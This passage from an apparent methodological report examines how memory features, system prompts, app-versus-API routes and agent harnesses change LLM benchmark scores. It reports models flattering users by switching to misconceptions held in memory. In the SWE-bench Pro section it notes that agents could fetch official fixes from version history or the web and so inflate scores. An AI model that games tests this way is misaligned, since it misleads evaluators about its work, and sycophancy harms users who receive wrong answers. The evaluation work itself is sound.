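| Full earlier conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

The effect on the moral dilemmas was much larger and depended heavily on the memory system. One possible reason is that a stored moral view looks like a preference the user wants the model to respect, while a stored mistake about chemistry looks wrong. Other models reacted similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer on 1.6% of the moral dilemmas with the full conversation and on 40.2% with Mem0.

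Bensal and colleagues then varied how the earlier conversation went. The figures below are the shares of moral dilemmas on which the model switched to the wrong answer.

| Earlier conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant supported the misconception | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| The assistant pushed back | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| The assistant pushed back and the user accepted the correction | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

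Pushback made almost no difference with Mem0, which mainly stores what the user said, so it kept the misconception but not the assistant's objection. Relabeling the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would process them too, reduced the rate of switching from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing Mem0's extraction with a short summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8%.

When the researchers presented the stored memories as earlier chat messages instead of a list, the switching rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 31.2% to 20.0%. This supports Jain and colleagues' suspicion that some of the effect comes from how the prompt introduces the information.

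Accurate memories can have the opposite effect. When the simulated user had been right, models corrected 38% to 43% of the answers they had first gotten wrong on science and medical questions, and 72% to 87% on moral dilemmas. The second range is uncertain because few answers were wrong without memory. GPT-5.2, for example, missed only about 10 of the 200 dilemmas.

A tester who corrects mistakes during a test creates this kind of accurate memory. The leap-year example is made up, but these results show the effect can be large.

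### Accuracy with memory on and off

Most people who ask a chat product mathematics or factual questions have saved memories unrelated to the question, such as their job or their dog's name. None of these three studies compares accuracy on a standard mathematics or factual test with and without such memories.

The closest evidence is that GPT-5.2's accuracy on the science and medical questions fell from 87.9% without memory to about 86% with it, or six to nine more wrong answers out of 398. But these memories came from conversations in which the user defended a wrong answer to the same question. Most of the drop came from the model switching to the user's answer, so there is little sign that memories lowered accuracy in any other way.

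A drop of 2 points under such unfavorable conditions suggests that ordinary memories have a small effect on this kind of question, but the result comes from one model on one set of questions. Memory could matter more in a product where it also changes the search queries or the length of the answer. Measuring a one-point effect would take thousands of questions, as with any other setting.

### Clean sessions and realistic ones

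To compare two models, or two values of another setting, evaluators should use clean sessions. Every question then starts from the same prompt, no trial affects another, and other people can repeat the test. The API is the easiest way to get a clean session, because the model receives only what the harness sends.

Testing a model in a clean session can understate how sycophantic it is in a product that has memory on by default. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic advice 30% of the time without context and about 75% of the time with a memory profile.

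Running the test in one real account measures the effect of only one person's memories, which may change during the test. It is better to prepare several memory profiles and ask all the questions with each one, restoring the profile before every question. The number of profiles then limits how far the result generalizes. Jain and colleagues used this design and collected up to 1,140 answers per model, but these came from only 38 people's profiles, so they grouped the answers by person when calculating the standard errors.

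Fixed profiles still leave out how a product decides what to store and retrieve. Those decisions can matter more than the choice of model. In one experiment, PersistBench inserted only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users turn memory on and off, but the vendors don't describe any control over such a threshold.

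To include these steps, an evaluator would have to open many new accounts, have the same conversations in each, and then ask each account a single test question. This is slow, and the vendor may change the memory system before the test ends. None of the three studies tested the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in this way, so their percentages don't apply directly to those products.

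## Custom instructions, system prompts and the choice of app or API

A model's standing instructions come before the question in its input. The vendor writes most of the instructions used in an app, while the evaluator writes those used in an API call. In recent tests, telling a model to act as an expert didn't reliably make it more accurate, and telling it to be brief made factual errors more likely. Apps and APIs differ in much more than their instructions. In a comparison from spring 2026, seven chatbots scored an average of 3.4 points lower in their apps than through their APIs.

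### What the model reads before the question

The model receives its instructions and the question as one long text. The vendor's system prompt comes first and may give the date, explain when to search the web and set a tone. The system prompt from the developer using the model comes next. In a test, that developer is the evaluator. The user's custom instructions, chosen personality and any saved memory follow, and then the conversation and the question. In ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the vendor is also the developer, so the first two prompts are a single text that users normally don't see.

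Suppose a user of one of these apps has set a custom instruction to answer in one sentence and asks a chemistry question. The model receives the vendor's text, then the custom instruction, then the question. An evaluator who sends the same question through the API without a system prompt gives the model only the question.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the path from question to answer into layers. These are the ones most likely to differ:

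| Layer | In an app | In an API call |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The user picks a name, but the vendor may route requests by account, subscription or experiment | The evaluator gives a model identifier |
| Vendor's system prompt | Present but hidden | Usually none |
| Evaluator's system prompt | None | Optional |
| Custom instructions, personality, memory | Present if the user has them on | None unless the evaluator adds them |
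| Temperature and thinking level | The vendor's defaults | The evaluator can set them where the model allows it |
| Search and other tools | May start automatically | Only on request |
| Treatment of the reply | Formatting, citations and possibly filters | Raw text |

Custom instructions, system prompts and the choice of app or API can each change the score reported under the same model name. A vendor can also change its app without notice. For example, according to States United's *AI and Elections*, Google AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links around February 2, 2026, partway through a study of election answers, and the change affected some topics more than others. Location and language can also alter a chatbot's answers, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

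### Expert personas

Many prompts begin with a line like "You are a world-class physics expert". In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested such lines on difficult academic benchmarks with six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Expert personas didn't reliably improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Personas with expertise in the wrong field sometimes reduced accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often reduced it.

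This pattern makes sense if a persona changes how a model answers but not what it knows. Telling a model to be a physicist doesn't teach it any physics, but telling it to be a toddler in effect asks it to answer badly. An evaluator therefore has little to gain from adding an expert persona. Casting a model as a playful companion for children might lower its performance, although the study didn't test that.

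Vendors' guidance often encourages users to assign roles to models, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn’t ask chatbots to act like an expert*. In the article, Lennart Meincke, one of the study's researchers, says personas matter less today than people assumed they would when language models first came out. All six models the study tested are now old, so it can't show how the leading models of late 2026 respond.

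According to Search Engine Journal, a University of Southern California study found that personas improved tone and safety but lowered factual accuracy, and that both effects were largest in the models most heavily trained to follow instructions. The two studies' findings differ on whether an expert persona does harm, but neither supports using one to raise a factual score.

### Instructions to be brief or agreeable

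The testing company Giskard measures factual errors with a benchmark called Phare. According to *Phare* (2025), its hallucination tests check whether a model states false things as true, refutes false claims such as conspiracy theories, and calls tools correctly. Giskard ran models with a neutral system instruction and with one asking for concise answers. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* reports that simple changes like this dramatically affected hallucination rates.

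Giskard suggests that a model forced to be brief can give only a short, inaccurate answer or an unhelpful refusal, and tends to give the inaccurate answer. DIGIT notes that this explanation is speculative. A correction can be shorter than an invented answer, such as "He didn't" in reply to a user who asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school. The instruction may instead signal that the user wants a quick answer rather than an argument about the question.

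A four-option multiple-choice benchmark would probably miss most of this effect, because its questions rarely rest on a false premise. The effect matters more for tests with free-text answers, and for users who save "be concise" as a custom instruction and forget about it.

Some chat products also let users choose a personality, such as a warmer or more direct one. None of these experiments varied that setting, but Giskard varied how confidently the user stated a false claim, and found that Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models were better than others at resisting the pressure to agree. More direct evidence comes from comparing a vendor's app, which has a personality by default, with its API.

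### Nine benchmarks through both routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to apps and APIs between March 6 and May 24, 2026. They tested two ChatGPT models, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. They asked each system every question five times through the app and five times through the API, always in a new chat with memory off. The app and API requests for a question went out within seconds of each other. The researchers turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they told it not to search.

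The questions were a condensed set of 858 from six common benchmarks, plus samples from three others. These are averages over the seven systems:

| Benchmark | API | App | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
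| BBQ (social bias) | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
| AITA (sycophancy) | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

All seven systems did worse in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The average gap across all nine benchmarks was 3.4 points, but the sycophancy test accounts for more than a third of that. Without it, the average gap is about 2.3 points.

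The sycophancy test presents a personal conflict twice, once as the poster told it and once with the moral roles reversed. A model fails if it sides with the poster both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the app. Six of the seven systems failed more often in the app, while GPT-5.3 Instant failed 3 percentage points less often, a difference that could be chance.

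Rankings also differed between the API and the app. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it slightly in the app. The rank correlation between API and app scores averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores were between about 92% and 96%. With scores that close, systems could also switch ranks between two runs of the same API, so the low correlations don't come only from the choice of app or API.

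GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest gap on a conventional benchmark, scoring 94% on WinoGrande through the API and 75% in the app. The gap varied a lot across the five trials, with a standard error of 4.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. Random changes in individual answers would have caused a variation of only about 3 points on a test with around 140 questions. Something therefore seems to have affected whole trials, which could happen if the app sometimes used another model or a lower thinking level. The researchers found no significant effects of account or request assignment, but they couldn't see how the vendor routed requests.

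The paper's abstract compares the gap between ChatGPT's app and API scores to the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The detailed results fit this comparison. GPT-5.4 scored 4.6 points lower in the app than through the API, where GPT-5.3 averaged 85.7% and GPT-5.4 averaged 88.9%. But the GPT-5.3 model was an Instant version and the GPT-5.4 model was a Thinking version, so the 3.2-point difference between them isn't due only to the newer release.

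### Reproducing the app through the API

If the app's hidden prompt caused the gap, adding that prompt to the API calls should narrow it. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the systems, using system prompts that other people had published. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%, so the prompt may explain why apps answer less consistently.

The published prompts didn't explain the lower scores. Adding them reduced the average accuracy gap by only 0.1 points, and 22 of the 45 comparisons still showed a significant difference. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Haiku 4.5, which had the largest sycophancy gap, wasn't among the five models.

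The researchers also varied temperature, top-p and the amount of reasoning for four models. Changing temperature or top-p had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight cases, a 2.2-point change in GPT-5.4's HellaSwag score. But they tested these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were small, so a different default thinking level could still explain some of the large gap on WinoGrande.

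Wang and colleagues also couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of each model, so their 3.4-point difference is between two products with matching names. That difference matters to someone who reads an API score and then uses the app, but it doesn't show how much an app's extra layers lower the score of a fixed model.

### Search can reverse the gap

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and through the API, with and without web search. They asked 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, three times under each of the four conditions, and collected all 4,812 answers within one week. They used ChatGPT without logging in, which rules out custom instructions and account memory.

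| Benchmark | Search | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, turning on search lowered the API's score by 7.9 points but the app's by only 1.5, so the app scored lower than the API without search and higher with it. Neither of the two gaps on BBQ was statistically significant.

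The BBQ result also conflicts with the larger comparison, where the same model scored 2.5 points higher in the app than through the API. In this study, it scored 2.8 points lower in the app with search off. The two studies used different BBQ questions, and one was run on paid business accounts while the other was run without logging in. A gap of 2 or 3 points for one model on one benchmark is evidently too unstable to use as a correction for other tests.

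Some of the disagreement between an app and an API is ordinary variation between runs. On BBQ without search, answers to the same question differed 8.9% of the time between two API runs, 10% between two app runs, and 13% between an API run and an app run. On SafetyBench, the rates were 4.3%, 8.2% and 10.3%, in the same order.

The app's and API's replies differed more than their scores did. Without search, 39% of the API's SafetyBench replies contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the app's. With search on, only 4% of the cited web pages appeared in both the app's and the API's replies. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found a similar split in product recommendations. ChatGPT's app relied mainly on editorial and review sites, while its API leaned towards manufacturers. Gemini's API used far more social and community sources than its app. An API test can therefore be a poor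 guide to the sources app users see, even if accuracy is similar.

### Safety behavior

Vendors add protections to their apps, but the evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely in apps than through the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Another model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants graded every reply for harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful behavior, such as pushing back.

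ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5, however, behaved somewhat worse in the app. Each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. The main results were the same when GPT-5 did the grading.

OpenAI's documentation presented both API models as a way to evaluate the models in the app. When the researchers retested one of these API models two months later, its behavior had completely reversed. A comparison between an app and an API can therefore be misleading if the evaluator collects their answers on different dates, even if the model's name stays the same.

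The direction of the difference also varies with the behavior measured. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven newer models, including GPT-5.5, answered psychological questionnaires through both the app and the API. Here too the apps weren't milder, as the models scored lower on hostility through the API. The researchers had thought the apps might have stronger restrictions. Questionnaire answers are, however, weak evidence of how a model treats its users.

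### The voting-question test

A dispute over election answers in autumn 2026 shows how much the choice of app or API can affect a published result. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Digital to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features on questions about 63 close US races, taken from popular Google searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarizes 151,872 answers collected by late October.

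In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven services answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

NPR covered the findings on November 2 in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of the work through an API, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026). The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Gardner's summary lists Claude as a platform without mentioning the API.

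Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) describes an earlier election test in which experts rated half of the models' answers inaccurate, and its authors acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as chatbots. But Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been missing, and did not claim they would have corrected the errors. The testers' check directly addresses whether they would have, so it is the better evidence so far.

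The strength of that evidence depends on the number of questions asked. Suppose Claude's true error rate were 33% through the API and 25% on the web. With 100 separate questions for each route, the standard error of the difference would be 6.4 points, so the measured rates could easily look similar. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error would be 2 points, and the gap would very likely show. A test that used the same questions for both routes would need fewer of them.

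The apps were also changing at the time. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now had built-in official voting information, including registration deadlines. An October average for ChatGPT may combine answers from before and after that change, and a plain API call wouldn't include the new information. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve responses to requests for voting advice. Someone who repeats the test through the API without a system prompt won't be testing that update.

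## The harness as a whole, and how it interacts with the model

A harness bundles many settings, and a harness that suits one model may lower another's score. In three large experiments that ran every model in every harness, the choice of model explained most of the variation in scores on some benchmarks, and the choice of harness did on others. Changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of two models. However, one study found little difference between harnesses on long AI research tasks.

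### Why testing one setting at a time is not enough

Most controlled comparisons change one setting and hold the rest fixed. With seven settings of two values each, an evaluator needs 8 runs to test the baseline and each change once, but 128 to test every combination. This method is reliable only if each setting has the same effect whatever the others are. That was not true on ARC-AGI-3, where the thinking level made a difference of about 45 points in one harness and 3 in another.

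One way to describe this is to split each score into five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is the difference between a model's average score over all harnesses and the overall mean. The harness effect is the difference between a harness's average score over all models and the overall mean. The interaction is the difference between the long-run average score of a particular model and harness pair and the sum of the overall mean, the model effect and the harness effect. Noise is the difference between the pair's score on a single run and its long-run average.

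Suppose two models take the same test in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Average | 56 | 54 | 55 |

The models tie on average, so both model effects are zero. The harness effects are +1 and −1. Adding these effects to the overall average of 55 gives a predicted score of 56 for both models in harness 1 and 54 in harness 2, and all four predictions are wrong by 4 points. The interaction is therefore 4 points, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Model A leads by 8 points in harness 1 and trails by 8 in harness 2. Someone who tried both harnesses on model A alone would conclude that harness 1 is 10 points better, but model B scores 6 points lower in harness 1 than in harness 2.

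Each effect's share of the variation is the sum of its squares over the four scores, divided by the total for all the effects. Here the model accounts for none of the variation, the harness for 6% and their interaction for 94%.

This ignores noise. On a test of 100 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points. The interaction is a quarter of (60 − 50 − 52 + 58), or 4 points. With independent runs its standard error would be 2.5 points, so the evidence of a real interaction would be weak. With 1,000 questions the standard error would be 0.8 points, and the evidence would be strong.

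*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls this two-by-two grid the smallest valid design, provided that the tasks, grader, API settings and stopping rules stay the same. Separating the interaction from noise also requires running each pair repeatedly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons ran each pair only once or twice, so it is unclear how much of a 5- or 7-point gap is due to the harness.

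### Three experiments that crossed models with harnesses

In the MedicalHarness experiment, Wang and colleagues ran each of the 25 model-harness pairs three times on every task, for 8,025 runs in total.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four harnesses (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) on six benchmarks, with four attempts at every task. Three models ran on all six benchmarks, for a total of 35,472 scheduled attempts. A fourth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran on only four of the benchmarks because it can't process images.

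*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data and updating business records. Each model-harness pair got one attempt per task.

Wang and colleagues calculated the shares of variation themselves. The other two papers don't give shares, but their published average scores imply them:

| Experiment | Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
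|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalHarness | Average of four kinds of medical task | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| When Agents Fail | VitaBench (customer services) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| When Agents Fail | Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| When Agents Fail | SWE-bench-45 (software bugs) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| When Agents Fail | ClawMark (multi-day workflows), three models | 29% | 30% | 42% |
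| When Agents Fail | AgentSkillOS (choosing and using skills), three models | 11% | 58% | 31% |
| When Agents Fail | LOCA-Bench (planning with long contexts) | 9% | 67% | 23% |
| Harness-Bench | 274 general tasks | 51% | 11% | 38% |

According to Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* (2026), *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the harness often affects performance more than the model does. The harness clearly matters more in two of the eight rows, the model matters more in four, and they matter about equally in the other two.

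The last column combines noise with the interaction between model and harness. MedicalHarness repeated its runs, so it can separate the two, and its 30% consists of 12% interaction and 18% noise. On average, rerunning the same model and harness therefore accounted for more variation than switching the harness for all models. On its data workflow tasks, where models rarely succeeded, noise accounted for 40% of the variation and the model for only 36%.

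Run-to-run variation explains only a small part of the interaction on SWE-bench-45. Each score averages 180 attempts, so this variation can add an error of only about 3 points, which would account for 3 or 4 of the 32 percentage points. MiniMax M3 fixed 63% of the bugs in OpenCode but 31% in Codex CLI. DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 32% in OpenCode and 36% in Codex CLI, so it trailed MiniMax M3 by 31 points in the first harness and led it by 5 in the second. This is the same pattern as in the two-by-two example, with an interaction of 9 points. Because the benchmark has only 45 bugs, a different selection might favor other pairs of model and harness.

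On LOCA-Bench, by contrast, Codex CLI was the best harness for all four models. MiniMax M3 scored 87% with it and 13% with Pi CLI. But on SWE-bench-45, Codex CLI was the worst harness for Kimi K2.7, which scored 11% with it.

Much of the apparent interaction in Harness-Bench came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65 out of 100 in OpenCode and 26 in Goose. Each of the other nine models varied by 5 to 9.5 points across the seven harnesses. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the choice of model accounts for 71% of the variation in scores, the harness for 11% and everything else for 17%. The remaining interaction is typically about 2 points per model-harness pair. Noise might explain all of this interaction, since a single run of 274 tasks can have a standard error of almost 3 points at these scores.

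Yao and colleagues also chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed the average score, which counts partial credit, by no more than 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Choosing a harness for each model is therefore of some use to people who need finished work.

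All these shares depend on which models are tested. If an experiment includes only models of similar ability, the model's share shrinks and the harness looks more important. On MedicalHarness's memory tasks, which involve finding facts in long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model across all five models, but 1.45 times as much across only the three main models. We therefore can't use a single percentage to describe how much the harness matters in general.

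### How well rankings agree across harnesses

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) asked whether two harnesses would rank the same models in the same order. They analyzed about 30,000 task attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models (counting thinking levels separately), 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks.

Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is the correlation to expect between models' results in two randomly chosen harnesses on the same tasks. For a benchmark with many tasks, it is close to

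M / (M + I)

where M is the variance of the differences between models that persist in every harness, and I is the variance of the interaction. If the persistent differences have a standard deviation of 10 and the interaction one of 5, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. If the two are the other way round, it is 0.2. In the two-by-two example, M is zero, and so is the reliability.

The highest and lowest of the nine benchmarks were far apart. The last column converts the reliability into the probability that two harnesses agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better, where random guessing would give 50%. This conversion assumes differences between models follow a normal distribution.

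| Benchmark | Inter-scaffold reliability | 95% interval | Chance that two harnesses agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 0.151 | 0.004 to 0.577 | 55% (50% to 70%) |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 0.852 | 0.631 to 0.947 | 82% (72% to 90%) |

The intervals are wide because the leaderboard used too few harnesses to show much about how harnesses differ in general. Online-Mind2Web has 13 models and two harnesses. CORE-Bench Hard has 34 models and three harnesses, but almost half of the possible model-harness pairs are missing. The two intervals don't overlap, though, so the difference between these benchmarks is probably real. The low value for Online-Mind2Web also fits the leaderboard's own results, in which OpenAI models did better in one harness and Claude models did better in the other.

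Adding tasks wouldn't fix this, because averaging over more tasks reduces the error that comes from the choice of tasks but doesn't shrink the interaction with the harness. Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of Online-Mind2Web's model ranking from 0.148 to 0.153, and would add at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helps more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

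The same leaderboard ranks complete systems very well, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. A buyer can use it to find which pair of model and harness performs best, even on benchmarks where it can't show which model is better.

A model can also get almost the same score in two harnesses while solving different tasks. In Harness-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average scores in Codex and OpenCode were within 0.6 points of each other. It fully completed 49 tasks in both harnesses, 25 only in Codex, and 31 only in OpenCode. Some of those 56 differences would also appear between two runs in the same harness.

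### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

Several organizations have run Claude Opus 4.5 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. Scale Labs, which created the benchmark, ran the model in SWE-Agent. Augment Code, which sells the coding agent Auggie, published its own runs on February 4, 2026 (Joobandi (2026), *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, used Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

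| Harness | Who ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale Labs | 45.89% |
| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.75% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.21% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.80% |

Joobandi quotes Scale's figure from its January 2026 leaderboard, and Future AGI found it still there on October 18.

The standard error of each score is about 1.8 points, so the differences among the last four could easily be due to chance. Joobandi credits Auggie's lead to its index of the whole codebase, which finds relevant code that a text search misses. The Terminus-2 result counts against this explanation, because a model with only a command line came within half a point of Auggie.

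The gap of almost 6 points between SWE-Agent and Auggie is too large to be chance, but it may not come from the harness alone. Future AGI notes that the cost and turn limits on Scale's leaderboard vary from row to row, and that Augment didn't state its budget. CAIS also found that agents could look up the official fix in a project's version history or download it from the web. CAIS blocked both routes, but testers who didn't may have published inflated scores.

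CAIS's figures for two other models include a reversal:

| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | Developer's published score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 50.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points in the shared harness, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4 in the developers' own figures. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, it scored 54.7%, so the harness accounts for more than half of the 7-point gap between GPT-5.4's shared-harness score and the score OpenAI reported. Switching from the shared harness to Codex CLI raised the scores of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and nano by 12 and 15 points.

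### Where the harness made little difference

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a large harness effect. It tested agents on 36 long research tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model, with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Scores ran from 0 to 1, relative to a deliberately weak starting version and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code each worked in Claude Code, in their developer's own harness and in OpenCode, with three attempts per task. For Claude Opus 4.7, the first two are the same harness.

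For each model, the best-of-three score varied by no more than 0.035 between harnesses. The average of the three attempts varied a little more. Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its own harness and 0.046 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5's was 0.019 and 0.014 higher. The other harnesses thus mainly helped these models repeat their good results more often. The three models ranked in the same order throughout.

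That last finding is less informative than it sounds. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 0.076, a larger difference than any change of harness made. Li and colleagues also tested GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only in Claude Code, where these two models and GPT-5.5 scored within 0.029 of one another. A shift as large as Kimi's could easily have changed their order.

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which asks questions about large codebases, gives a similar picture on a different kind of task.

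| Model | Developer's own harness | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 40.8 | 36.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 30.0 |

Each model scored a few points higher in its developer's harness. The interaction is only 0.3 points, so the same model led by roughly the same margin. The same two models changed places on SWE-bench Pro.

### What may decide when the harness matters

In many tests, harnesses differ mainly in how often the model delivers an answer at all. Wang and colleagues tested models on two kinds of medical task. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, scores on the questions answered in every harness varied by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses. The share of questions answered varied by up to 54 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs on calculation tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) recommends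 measuring first whether a run made a genuine attempt and then how well the genuine attempts scored.

A run that ends normally can still score poorly. On ClawMark, Kimi K2.7 ended every run normally in Codex CLI but averaged 12 points out of 100. In OpenCode, it ended 88% of its runs normally and averaged 70.

The harness also matters more when a task doesn't fit in the model's context. Wang and colleagues built a test harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time, and limited the model's input to 65,536 tokens. Without summaries of older material, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on hospital web tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because 67 of 72 runs exceeded the limit. On shorter calculation tasks, switching off the summaries made almost no difference. Future AGI describes an August 2026 study of coding with a small context window. In that study, a harness that shortened old tool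 results and intervened when work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

Other differences depend on the model's habits. Qwen3.8-27B did badly in Goose partly because it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through the command line. In Wang and colleagues' test harness, removing a planning tool cut GPT-OSS-120B's success on the web tasks by 18 points, and its typical run shrank from about 176 turns to 63. Qwen3.6-35B's success rate didn't change, so testing only one of these models would not have shown that the tool's effect depends on the model.

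If the harness makes the important decisions, a test may stop measuring the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection benchmark whose harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models scored 97.5 each, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left these decisions to the model and graded the data against the correct records, eight models that had been indistinguishable ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Neither change alone separated the models properly.

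Long research tasks may be less sensitive to the harness because the agent gets feedback on its work and has hours to recover from a failed command or a poor idea. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that a harness optimized for such work could still help. They had another model revise Claude Code's standing instructions over four rounds, adding, for example, an instruction to restore the best version before finishing. The revisions raised LongCat-2.0's average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop them and by 0.06 on similar tasks, with no clear gain on other kinds of task.

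Stronger models may also lose less performance in an unsuitable harness, but the evidence from Harness-Bench is mixed. Across its ten models, those with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). This pattern did not appear in the share of tasks completed in full (+0.16). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, completed 32% of tasks in full in the Hermes harness and 23% in Claude Code.

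## What to record, and which settings fit which claim

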